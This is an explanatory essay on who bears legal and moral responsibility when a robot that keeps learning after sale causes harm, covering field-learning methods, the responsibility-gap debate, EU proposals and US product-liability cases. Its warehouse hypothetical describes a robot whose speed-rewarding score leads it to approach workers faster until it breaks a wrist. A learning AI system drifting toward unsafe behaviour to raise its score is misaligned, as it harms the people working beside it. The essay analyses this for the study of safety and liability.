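# Who is responsible for harm caused by a robot that keeps learning after it is sold

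## What does it mean for a robot to keep learning after it is sold?

Many recent robots use a trained model, a large mathematical function that turns camera images, joint positions and often a written instruction into movements. Engineers choose the function's form and then train it, rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers (the parameters) until its output matches recorded examples of the task or earns a high score for results. A common recent type, the vision-language-action model, is first trained on images and text from the web, then learns movement from recordings of people steering robots by remote control.

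Field learning is any change to a robot's behaviour that comes from data or experience gathered after someone bought the robot or put it into service. It causes legal problems because product liability and safety certification were both developed for products whose design is settled at the time of sale. An inspector examines one unit and assumes the rest are like it, and a court traditionally looks at the product's condition when it left the factory. After a year of learning at a customer's site, a robot may no longer match the unit the inspector examined.

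### Four ways a sold robot can change

The plainest case is a robot that adjusts its own parameters while it works. Usually this means reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries an action, receives a score, and shifts its parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, describe a light version of the method from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. They left the large model untouched and trained two small networks beside it. One network, the actor, edits each movement that the large model proposes. The other, the critic, estimates how well the edited movement will turn out. The actor learns by minimising

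−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the movement that the large model proposed in situation x, a is the actor's edited version, Q is the critic's estimate, and β sets how hard the second term pulls the actor back towards the proposal. Engineers pick β in advance. They therefore decide how strongly the robot sticks to its original behaviour, but they do not decide what it does when it departs from it. With between 15 minutes and 5 hours of practice data, the robot got through the hardest part of its tasks up to three times faster. When plugging in an Ethernet cable it took to pressing and wiggling the connector, a trick that appears nowhere in the human demonstrations. If every customer's robot practised like this, the result would be local learning: field learning that changes one robot, or the robots at one site, so that units of the same type come to differ.

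People on site can also teach the robot by steering it through a task or taking over when it goes wrong, and the recording becomes training data. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Physical Intelligence project, tagged every human correction as a good action, which is reasonable if experts always correct well. That is a mild assumption for trained operators, but a shift supervisor who is behind on orders may push a robot to hurry, and that correction would also be tagged as good. The teacher doesn't need to work for the manufacturer. Since 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a beta programme upload their own data, fine-tune the company's models and run the result on their own robots. An integrator, meaning a firm that builds the robot into a customer's workplace and may configure or retrain it, could do the same for a client.

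A robot that keeps a memory can change its behaviour even while every parameter of its model stays fixed. Its software saves corrections, notes or routines and feeds the relevant ones into the model at the next decision. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the "harness", the surrounding software that holds the memory, the tools and the control loop, and says that both can change from one round of development to the next. The memory may be short, as in one test from *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), where the robot gets five tries at flinging a cloth of unknown weight, between 0.1 and 2 kilograms, and has to use earlier flings to refine each new one. Memory may also last longer, and the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes saved guidance and callable routines that carry over to later tasks.

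In fleet learning, the manufacturer pools data from many robots, retrains the model centrally and sends the new version to all of them. Updates can be monthly or far more frequent. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent a new version of a shared model to 16 robots after every 50 training steps.

When something goes wrong, it matters who started the change, who could have noticed it and who could have reversed it. The answers depend on the product's design, but these are the usual ones.

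| Kind of change | Who starts it | Who can see it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment on the robot | The robot's software, under rules the manufacturer set | People on site see only the changed behaviour; the manufacturer sees more if the robot reports back | The manufacturer, or the owner if the robot has a reset |
| Teaching | The user or integrator | The teacher sees the lesson, but not everything it altered | Whoever kept the earlier version |
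| Stored memory | A user's correction, or the robot's software | Anyone with access to the memory, where the entries are readable | Anyone with the right to delete an entry |
| Central retraining | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; the owner may see a version number | The manufacturer, or an owner who may refuse updates |

Memory is the easiest of these to audit. In *BetaMem* (2026), a scheme for robot memory, each new version of the memory rules keeps a link to its parent and the information needed for a rollback, and every later response carries the version number of the rules. Retraining is harder to audit because a retrained skill has no changelog, as Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, and engineers can check it only statistically, by running it many times. They add that going back to earlier parameters restores a robot that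 was competent in its earlier surroundings, which may have changed since, for example if the owner has moved the shelves.

### Ordinary updates and locked models

A change made after sale is field learning if the robot behaves differently because its model trained on customers' data. If engineers fix a bug or add a feature from their own specification, the change is an ordinary software update, even if it arrives over the same wireless link in the same week. Some cases are borderline. An engineer who reads accident reports and lowers a speed cap has used field data, but the change is closer to an update because a person chose the new behaviour and can state it in a sentence.

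New surroundings can also make a robot seem to have learned when it has not. A locked model is a trained model whose parameters stay fixed in use, so it processes the same input in the same way until someone installs an update. A robot with a locked model may drive faster than anyone has seen it drive after it is moved to a building with wide aisles, but it would have driven that way in wide aisles on its first day. One can check whether a robot has learned by replaying an old sensor recording. If it responds in month 14 as it did in month 1, allowing for any randomness in the model, the new building caused the change in its driving.

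Memory complicates the test. If a robot has a locked model but saves notes, a replay to the model alone would show no change, while a replay to the whole robot, including its notes, might show a large one. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully describe the model as locked even though the robot keeps learning.

### What robots do in practice

The best evidence that robots improve from work in the field comes from a few large experiments. Amin and colleagues trained robots in rounds. In each round, the robots attempted a task many times while a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over by remote control. A separate network then learned to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remained before success. The team retrained the robot's model on all the data collected so far, including failed attempts, tagging each action by whether it had turned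 out better than predicted. They then ran the model with the tag set to "positive".

Successful completions per hour more than doubled on the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and failures fell by about half. The team ran the espresso task for 13 hours straight. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human takeovers. Output per hour fell after the first round, then roughly doubled after the second. A customer whose robot stopped learning after the first round would therefore have had a slower robot than the one delivered.

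The scoring rule in that experiment matters for accidents because it rewards speed. The robot loses one point for every time step and receives a large additional penalty if the attempt fails. The rule rewards gentleness only if the person marking the attempt counts roughness as a failure.

Fleet learning has produced larger improvements. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised tabletop jobs such as packing a phone, its charger and its manual into a box. The training software took the last seconds of each failed attempt, searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments, and gave those moments extra weight in retraining. Success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials, on two robots that had contributed no data. The average across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. But when only eight robots contributed data, the retrained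 model performed worse than before retraining on two tasks, phone packing and stool assembly. During learning, robots on the same task could also be running different versions of the shared model, so a fleet meant to be uniform may at times not be.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gain with fewer machines. Their 16 robots gathered about 60 robot-hours of data in four hours, and the shared model reached an average score of 0.95 over eight tasks. On the long tasks, such as brewing tea, it scored 0.91, while a model trained only on demonstrations scored 0.68.

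People supervised all of these robots as they learned. In every experiment, they labelled the outcomes and stood by to reset the scene, and in most they also stood by to take over from the robot. Physical Intelligence and the robot maker AgiBot, where most of Wang's team works, also measured the performance of their own systems. The results show that the methods work under these conditions, but they are weak evidence of how a robot would perform when left alone with a customer.

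Nobody appears to have published a count of robots that keep learning on their own after they are sold, but indirect evidence suggests there are very few. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, found that most humanoid systems train before deployment and then stay frozen. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) reports the same of robots built on large general-purpose models, but describes an exception, a research robot in a working library whose model adapted to identifying Chinese books. For reinforcement learning generally, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe a habit of "train-then-fix", in which developers freeze the system and retrain it when performance drops. They want this habit to end, so they have reason to cite robots that learn continually, but the two commercial systems they describe as doing so are a code-completion tool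 and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders.

Warehouses already use learned models. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reported on one such model in July 2026, which the company says halved the number of times a robot's failure required human help. However, a robot can use a learned model without continuing to learn in the warehouse. The closest example to a mobile robot that learns there comes from research. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) cites LiReN, a 2024 navigation system that kept improving through reinforcement learning in open, unprepared surroundings.

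Unsupervised adjustment of parameters on the robot is probably rare in products on sale in December 2026. Simple stored memory is common. A household robot vacuum that saves a floor map and uses it to plan its route has changed its behaviour from experience after sale. More ambitious forms of learning may arrive as small additions to the robot's main model. Nguyen and colleagues see post-deployment changes moving into small, reversible modules while the main model stays the same, and the small actor network of Xu and colleagues fits that description.

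### Paying afterwards, permitting beforehand

Two legal systems deal with dangerous products: certification, which decides whether a product may go on sale, and liability, which decides who pays after it causes harm.

An injured person can base a liability claim on negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken, where that failure causes harm. A negligence claim against the manufacturer, meaning the firm that makes the robot or sells it under its own name, depends on what the manufacturer tested, knew and ignored. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the law requires, and that the defect caused the injury. American and EU law test for defect differently.

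The main EU certification procedure is conformity assessment, which shows before sale that a product meets the safety rules. Manufacturers assess many products themselves, but for some the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to do the assessment. The United States has no general equivalent for industrial robots, although its medical regulator reviews many devices before sale.

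The two systems can produce different results. A product can pass its assessment and still be found defective in court, and a careful manufacturer can owe money under strict liability. The EU is also replacing both sets of rules this winter. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and its Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

### The warehouse robot

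A hypothetical case can help show how these rules apply. A manufacturer sells 400 mobile warehouse robots, which run 16 hours a day. Each robot adapts its approach speed to its own site. Once a month, the manufacturer retrains the robots' shared model and sends out the new version. In month 14, a robot that has learned to approach faster breaks a worker's wrist.

These robots use both local learning and fleet learning. Each robot learns its own approach speed, so two robots from the same production line may by now close the last metres at different speeds. All 400 robots share one model, which has already changed about a dozen times. If every robot runs every day, the fleet logs 6,400 robot-hours a day, or 192,000 in a 30-day month, which is more than any staff of human labellers could watch. The experiment by Wang and colleagues logged about 60.

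A robot might come to approach faster if its score, like the one Amin and colleagues used, drops by a point with each step. Every quick arrival that hurts nobody then counts in favour of speed. After 13 months without an injury, the robot's experience included no example of the injury that was about to happen.

After an accident, an investigator would have to distinguish between three possible causes. The local speed setting may have been dangerous by itself. The latest shared model may have been slower to recognise a person reaching across an aisle. Or the setting and the model may have been dangerous only together, because the robot learned its speed while running the month-12 model and was now using it with the month-14 model, a combination that perhaps nobody had tried. The investigator would need the robot's local settings on the day, the version of the shared model and the sensor recording.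 Even with a complete record, they would find no engineer who programmed the faster approach and nobody at the warehouse who asked for it.

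## Is anyone to blame for behaviour that nobody programmed?

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether it is fair to blame anyone for an injury like the warehouse worker's broken wrist, when nobody programmed or requested the behaviour that caused it. Part of that argument applies in law, because a negligence claim also depends on what a person could have foreseen. But a court can sometimes make a firm compensate the injured person without finding anyone at fault.

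### Matthias's argument

The debate began when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), asked who is responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the ordinary idea that it is fair to hold people responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With most machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it describes what the machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that.

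No manual can list behaviour that a machine has yet to learn. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own gait. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer sold a dog that walked. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
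2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its manufacturer can neither predict nor control what it does in a given situation.
3. The operator often cannot either, because the machine works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
4. For some harms, therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but he thinks it won't, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs.

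The claim that manufacturers lose control of a learning robot is true of single acts, but it is much too strong when applied to the range of acts the robot can perform. Matthias points out that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so designers have to permit mistakes. Manufacturers can still restrict which mistakes are possible by giving the robot an operating envelope, meaning fixed limits on speed, force, space and task that learning cannot alter. A robot that cannot move quickly near people will still make mistakes, but fewer of them will cause serious injury.

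Matthias considers whether statistical prediction would be enough. In a footnote, he supposes that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but argues that this would not guarantee against errors. Requiring a guarantee is stricter than the standard people apply to other products. A carmaker knows that a few brakes in every hundred thousand will fail, and nobody thinks that not knowing which ones excuses a badly designed brake.

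### Choosing to sell a machine that will change

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, rejects the idea that technical progress makes the responsibility gap inevitable. She argues that people would have to decide to release machines that nobody can fully predict, and then separately decide that nobody should answer for them. Her argument applies especially to field learning, which is usually optional. The warehouse manufacturer could have sold its robots with a locked model, but somebody there decided to let them learn.

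In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say over the launch. Even Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without a proper warning of its dangers, though he calls this "a different point". It is hard to see why, since a passenger stuck on the 34th floor could blame the manufacturer for the inadequate warning.

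But a deliberate choice can still be reasonable. Suppose the manufacturer capped the robots' speed, ran long trials and warned its customers, and the robots prevented more injuries than they caused. Whoever chose to release them did nothing wrong. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases to a bridge that collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution, where society accepts that nobody is to blame.

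Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute, because engineers and courts have established what reasonable care means for bridges but nobody has yet done so for learning machines. Simpson and Müller would require the risk of failure to be as low as is technically feasible, which in practice could leave engineers to judge their own work. Courts used to rely on doctors in much the same way to decide whether other doctors had been negligent, but they have been moving away from that approach.

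### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist. She had no control of the car at that moment and could not have known when a seizure would come. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, uses this example to argue against Matthias. Most people, it argues, would still hold her responsible because she knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. Similarly, people who use a self-driving car cannot predict a particular crash, the chapter argues, but they know, or ought to know, that the car may hit a cyclist.

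The common law reached a similar position long before learning machines. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went exploring, a lamp fell in, and the explosion burned him badly. The judges held that there was liability because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. American courts commonly ask whether the injury came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless, which often leads to the same answer.

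Blame then depends largely on how broadly we describe the harm. Anyone can foresee that a robot might hurt someone, and if that were enough, every seller would be to blame for every accident. Perhaps nobody foresaw the specific danger, that a speed learned with the month-12 model would be unsafe with the month-14 model. But an engineer could have foreseen before the first sale that a robot scored on speed may learn to go faster near people. This intermediate description is the most useful because it suggests a precaution. A manufacturer that never considered this risk looks careless, even though it could not have predicted which robot would speed up or when.

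The chapter names the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible. That fits a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon better than a warehouse owner, who knows that robots can hit people but has probably never seen the scoring rule. The chapter also accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. A robot might learn to steady itself against a storage rack and loosen it over several months, until the rack falls on someone after the robot has left the aisle. Calling that a foreseeable injury from heavy equipment would make the category too broad to guide anyone.

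### Blame, explanation and prevention

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described one of several responsibility gaps. He was concerned with culpability, which means deserving blame. People can also owe each other an explanation of what they did, public bodies owe one to citizens, and those who design, sell or use a machine have a duty to prevent harm. If nobody deserves blame for the broken wrist, the manufacturer may still owe the worker an explanation, and its engineers still had a duty to ask what their scoring rule would encourage. Blame was also hard to assign before machines could learn, because many people in a large organisation can each contribute a little to the same harm.

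Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that too many people are responsible, not too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would still wrong the parents if he shrugged and called it bad luck, and they may ask him to account for what happened. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they took every proper care. The programmers, testers, safety consultants and users of a robot may all have to answer for one accident under this test. Unlike a firm under strict liability, someone who is answerable in this sense can escape blame and payment by showing that they took care.

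Kiener admits that his view is hard to put into practice, because nobody can call every contributor to account and it would be unfair to pick out a few. He thinks it can be enough for the lorry driver to say briefly that he did his best and failed, but an injured warehouse worker would want to know why the robot had sped up, and only someone with access to its records could explain that. *Find the Gap* (2024) adds that the people inside such systems are rarely in positions where those they harm can ask them for an answer. The engineer who wrote the scoring rule, for example, will probably never meet the worker.

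Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), Tigard thinks that no gap remains once the concepts are clear. That seems right for explaining and preventing harm, since people can still do both. It is less convincing for blame, because clearer concepts do not make a careful manufacturer careless.

The handbook chapter suggests that a lack of blame may not matter, because engineers can correct a machine to prevent a repeat without anyone being punished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can reliably escape blame will take less care. A duty to pay gives firms another reason to be careful, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may simply absorb the cost.

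### Dogs and employees

For most of his paper, Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is in law. Lawyers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, argues that some robots are meant to be unpredictable, so courts will struggle to say what a careful manufacturer should have foreseen. He would presume negligence unless the firm had monitored its robots, built in an emergency brake and kept supplying support and patches. If it had, the injured person would have to prove negligence in the usual way. Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, thinks existing American law already balances safety and innovation fairly, and will continue to as robots become more autonomous. The broken wrist fits Hubbard's view, since a collision at speed is a familiar kind of accident. The falling rack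 is closer to the cases Rachum-Twaig describes, where it is hard to say what the manufacturer should have foreseen.

The law has long dealt with animals, which are also property that learns. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal pays for the harm it does even if they were careful, while the keeper of a tame animal pays without being at fault only if they knew that particular animal was dangerous. Under German law, the keeper of a pet pays even without fault, but the keeper of a working animal can avoid liability by proving they took proper care. None of these rules requires the keeper to have foreseen the particular incident.

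For robots, however, the animal rules place the duty on the wrong person, the keeper, which here would be the warehouse. Unlike a dog, a robot has a manufacturer that chose how it learns and can change its behaviour remotely. The test for tame animals also relies on the animal's past conduct. After 13 months without an injury, the robot would have seemed tame, but an update the next morning could make that record an unreliable guide to its behaviour. A fleet update can also spread a harmful habit to 399 other robots, whereas a dog that learns to bite doesn't pass the habit on.

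Employment is in some ways a closer comparison, because a warehouse robot does a job for someone's profit and its owner may have trained it. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of the job, even if they chose, trained and supervised those employees well. Johnson mentions this rule, known as vicarious liability, among the precedents that could make people responsible for machines they do not control.

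Treating the robot like an employee is difficult because an employer pays for an employee's wrong, and a robot cannot be negligent when it owes nobody a duty of care. A court would need a substitute test, such as whether the same movement would have been careless if a human worker had made it. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a similar test, adding that once machines outperform people, courts should compare them with other available machines. Someone would still have to decide whether the "employer" is the warehouse that uses the robot or the manufacturer that retrains it every month. The robot also has no job or savings to lose, so the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit would not deter it as it might a human employee.

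### The European Parliament's electronic person

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the Commission for new civil law rules on robotics. The resolution, which the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux had drafted, repeated much of Matthias's reasoning. In it, Parliament warned that existing law might not cover robots that learn from their own varied experience and behave in unforeseeable ways. The resolution was not binding, because the Commission decides whether to propose EU legislation.

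The resolution said that once the people ultimately responsible had been found, their liability should reflect how much they had instructed the robot and how autonomous it was. The longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Training time is a poor measure of influence, though the rule has some appeal where a customer has spent a year teaching a robot bad habits. A supervisor who once teaches a robot to hurry may do more harm than a colleague who spends months teaching it to stack boxes, and extra training can make a robot safer. The resolution also cautioned against confusing skills that a person had taught with skills that the robot had learned by itself. The warehouse robot mostly taught itself to approach faster, so the rule would not identify a trainer to hold responsible.

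The resolution also said that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. For the long run, it asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots their own legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. This was one of several options it listed, including compulsory insurance. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes judging someone because they deserve it from judging them because it will have good effects. The case for electronic personality rests on effects, so it does not require robots to deserve blame. A company is also a legal person, and people can sue it whether or not it has a conscience.

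But a company normally has its own assets and people who run it. A robot would have only the money or insurance that someone gave it, and a manufacturer could give it very little and leave the injured person to sue the machine. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant similarly warned in 2017 that people could use such legal persons to shield themselves from liability. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics wrote to the Commission against the proposal. They said that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personality suited a robot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that legal personhood could draw attention away from the people who ought to be preventing harm.

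The Commission never proposed electronic personality. Its expert group concluded in 2019 that the law did not need it, because existing people and organisations could bear responsibility for the harm. In October 2020 Parliament itself stated in a resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The rule about the length of training did not become EU law either, and the EU revised its product liability rules instead.

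## How does American product liability treat a product that changes after sale?

Product liability law in the United States varies by state, and judges have made most of it. Lawyers often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts don't have to follow it, and those in Pennsylvania, for example, have declined to adopt it.

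### The robot on the day of sale

Under section 2 of the Restatement, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a product is defective only if it had a fault "at the time of sale or distribution". The fault can lie in the manufacture of that unit, the design or the warnings. Florida has a similar rule. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) explained that a person claiming strict liability must show that the defect existed both at the time of the accident and while the manufacturer still had the product.

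The rule protects manufacturers from paying for what happens to a product in other people's hands. A company that makes ladders can't stop a customer from leaving one out in the rain for ten years. The manufacturer of the warehouse robots has more control over how its product changes, because it wrote the rules by which the robots learn and sends them a new model every month.

Much depends on how the injured worker's lawyer describes the defect, because it must have existed when the robot was sold. A claim that the robot approaches people too fast fails, because the robot did not do that at the time of sale. The lawyer can instead identify a defect that was present at sale by arguing that the robot could learn to approach people too fast and nothing prevented it.

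With fleet learning, the worker could also argue that sending out the month-14 model was a new "distribution," because the manufacturer trained that model itself and chose to send it out. A court could then assess whether the model was defective on that day. This argument would not help if the fault lay only in the robot's local speed setting, which nobody distributed.

*Liability in robotics* (Mitchell, 2018) quotes a US Chamber of Commerce institute that called learning after sale a "key overriding issue" for the law on robots. No reported American decision yet appears to depend on something a product learned after sale, so lawyers have to argue from cases about programs that do not change, driver-assistance systems and machines that customers altered.

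### Whether software counts as a product

Strict liability applies to products but not services, and for a long time it was unclear which category software belonged to. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (January 2022) reported that courts had largely found software not to be a product. It discussed a possible exception, *Holbrook v. Prodomax*, which arose from a death on a robotic assembly line.

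In July 2015, Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan trailer-hitch factory, went to free a jammed robot. Retractable walls divided the line into zones, and a request to enter one zone shut down only that zone. She climbed over a lowered wall into the next zone, which was still running. Sensors there apparently registered a full fixture as empty, and another robot reached in with a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door would stop all of it.

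Her husband argued that the original programming was negligent and that it was not a product. He did so partly because Michigan caps damages in product liability cases. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan held that the program was a product or a component of one, and also part of the line's design, even though engineers wrote it after installing the line. The negligence claim therefore failed and the cap applied. Claims against Prodomax, the integrator, continued because it had foreseen that workers might climb between zones and had installed the walls partly to stop them. FANUC, which made the robots, had already left the case by agreement. The court did not decide whether the line was defective, and there seems to be no later published decision on this.

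The decision helps the injured warehouse worker somewhat, because it treats a program that engineers completed at the customer's site as part of the design. But those engineers wrote the program themselves, so a court would have to go further to treat a speed that a robot learned on its own over 14 months as part of the design.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. It would rarely matter for a robot, because robots usually injure people by moving rather than by expressing ideas.

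A robot sold with its software inside is plainly a product, and under the reasoning in *Holbrook* its model is a component. The case is harder when a company supplies only a model, which a customer then fine-tunes and runs on someone else's robot. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that such a company could be liable for a defective component. She would have courts consider how widely a technology can cause harm rather than whether it is tangible.

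### A fault that only one robot has

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. Sharkey gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. This is the easiest kind of defect to prove, since the manufacturer's own plans set the standard. Local learning can look like a manufacturing defect, because one robot out of 400 behaves dangerously while the others do not.

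A manufacturing defect is hard to prove when the manufacturer intended the robot to change. A robot built to adjust its approach speed is following its design when it does so. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made a related argument that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects because experts had not yet settled how to classify them. Judge Beth Bloom of the Southern District of Florida called this "specious". The plaintiffs had no evidence that the car's software differed from what Tesla intended, and a manufacturing defect affects a particular unit rather than a whole product line.

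A manufacturing claim could still work if the robot failed to meet one of its specifications. Suppose the design limits every robot to half a metre per second near people, but a faulty installation left the limit out of one unit. That robot was defective on delivery, even if it took a year to learn to go faster. John Villasenor gives another example in Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*. A company sells software for reading medical scans and promises that it will learn from radiologists' corrections, but forgets to include that feature. The software then improves more slowly than it should, and an injured patient might claim a manufacturing defect.

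Sometimes an injured person does not have to identify the defect. Section 3 of the *Restatement Third, Torts* allows a court to infer a defect at the time of sale from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The inference is easy if a new robot drives into a wall on its first morning, but the rule becomes less useful as the robot learns. By month 14, the manufacturer can point to a year of local learning, a dozen new models and perhaps a rearranged warehouse as other explanations.

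### The learning process as the design

A design claim avoids most of these problems because the manufacturer designed the learning process before the sale. Villasenor imagines scan-reading software that gets better at spotting some abnormalities and much worse at spotting others. A patient could argue that its designers should have built it to improve without that trade-off. The same argument applies to a robot that becomes faster but less safe.

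States use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective, and some, including Florida, use both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. People who have worked beside a slow robot for a year probably expect it to stay slow, but the manufacturer would reply that it had advertised a robot that adapts.

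The risk-utility test compares a product's danger with the cost of reducing it. The Restatement's version requires the injured person to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted this demanding version, although most apply some form of risk-utility test. Showing the jury a safer design will strengthen the injured person's case whether or not the court requires one.

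For the warehouse robot, the obvious alternative is a speed cap that learning can't alter. Suppose the robot had learned to cover its last two metres at 1 metre per second, and the cap would have held it to 0.5. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so halving the speed would cut the energy of a collision to a quarter. Each approach would take two seconds longer, so at 60 approaches an hour the robot would lose two minutes, or about 3% of its working time. A jury might well consider that loss reasonable. The worker would still have to show that the cap would probably have prevented the injury, and a heavy robot can break a wrist even at 0.5 metres per second if it pins someone against a rack.

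A missing test fits more naturally into a negligence claim than a design defect claim, because testing is something the manufacturer does and not a part of the robot. But the robot could include an automatic check. Whenever a new shared model arrived, the software could replay recorded encounters with people and restore the original approach speed if the robot responded too slowly. That design would have addressed the danger of using a speed learned with the month-12 model after the switch to the month-14 model.

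*Benavides* is the best indication so far of how a jury might react to a claim about missing limits. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was injured. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator and that he alone caused the crash.

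According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They pointed out that General Motors already restricted where drivers could use its system. They did not claim that the car had learned anything dangerous. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

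Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

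If the verdict stands, it will support claims that a manufacturer should have limited what a learning robot could do. Capping the speed a robot can adopt through learning is like restricting where drivers can use Autopilot, since both keep the machine within conditions its engineers considered. However, Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product. Nobody has settled whether the relevant date for a robot with a new model is when the robot left the factory or when the manufacturer trained the model.

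The case also shows that reconstructing an accident may be hard. Tesla's expert ran crash tests, and Bloom excluded those done in daylight at 25 miles per hour because they were too unlike a crash at night at more than 60. A manufacturer could face the same objection if it tested a robot with factory settings to explain what a robot did in its 14th month of use. Both sides would need a copy of the robot's learned settings from the day of the accident.

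### Warning people that a robot will change

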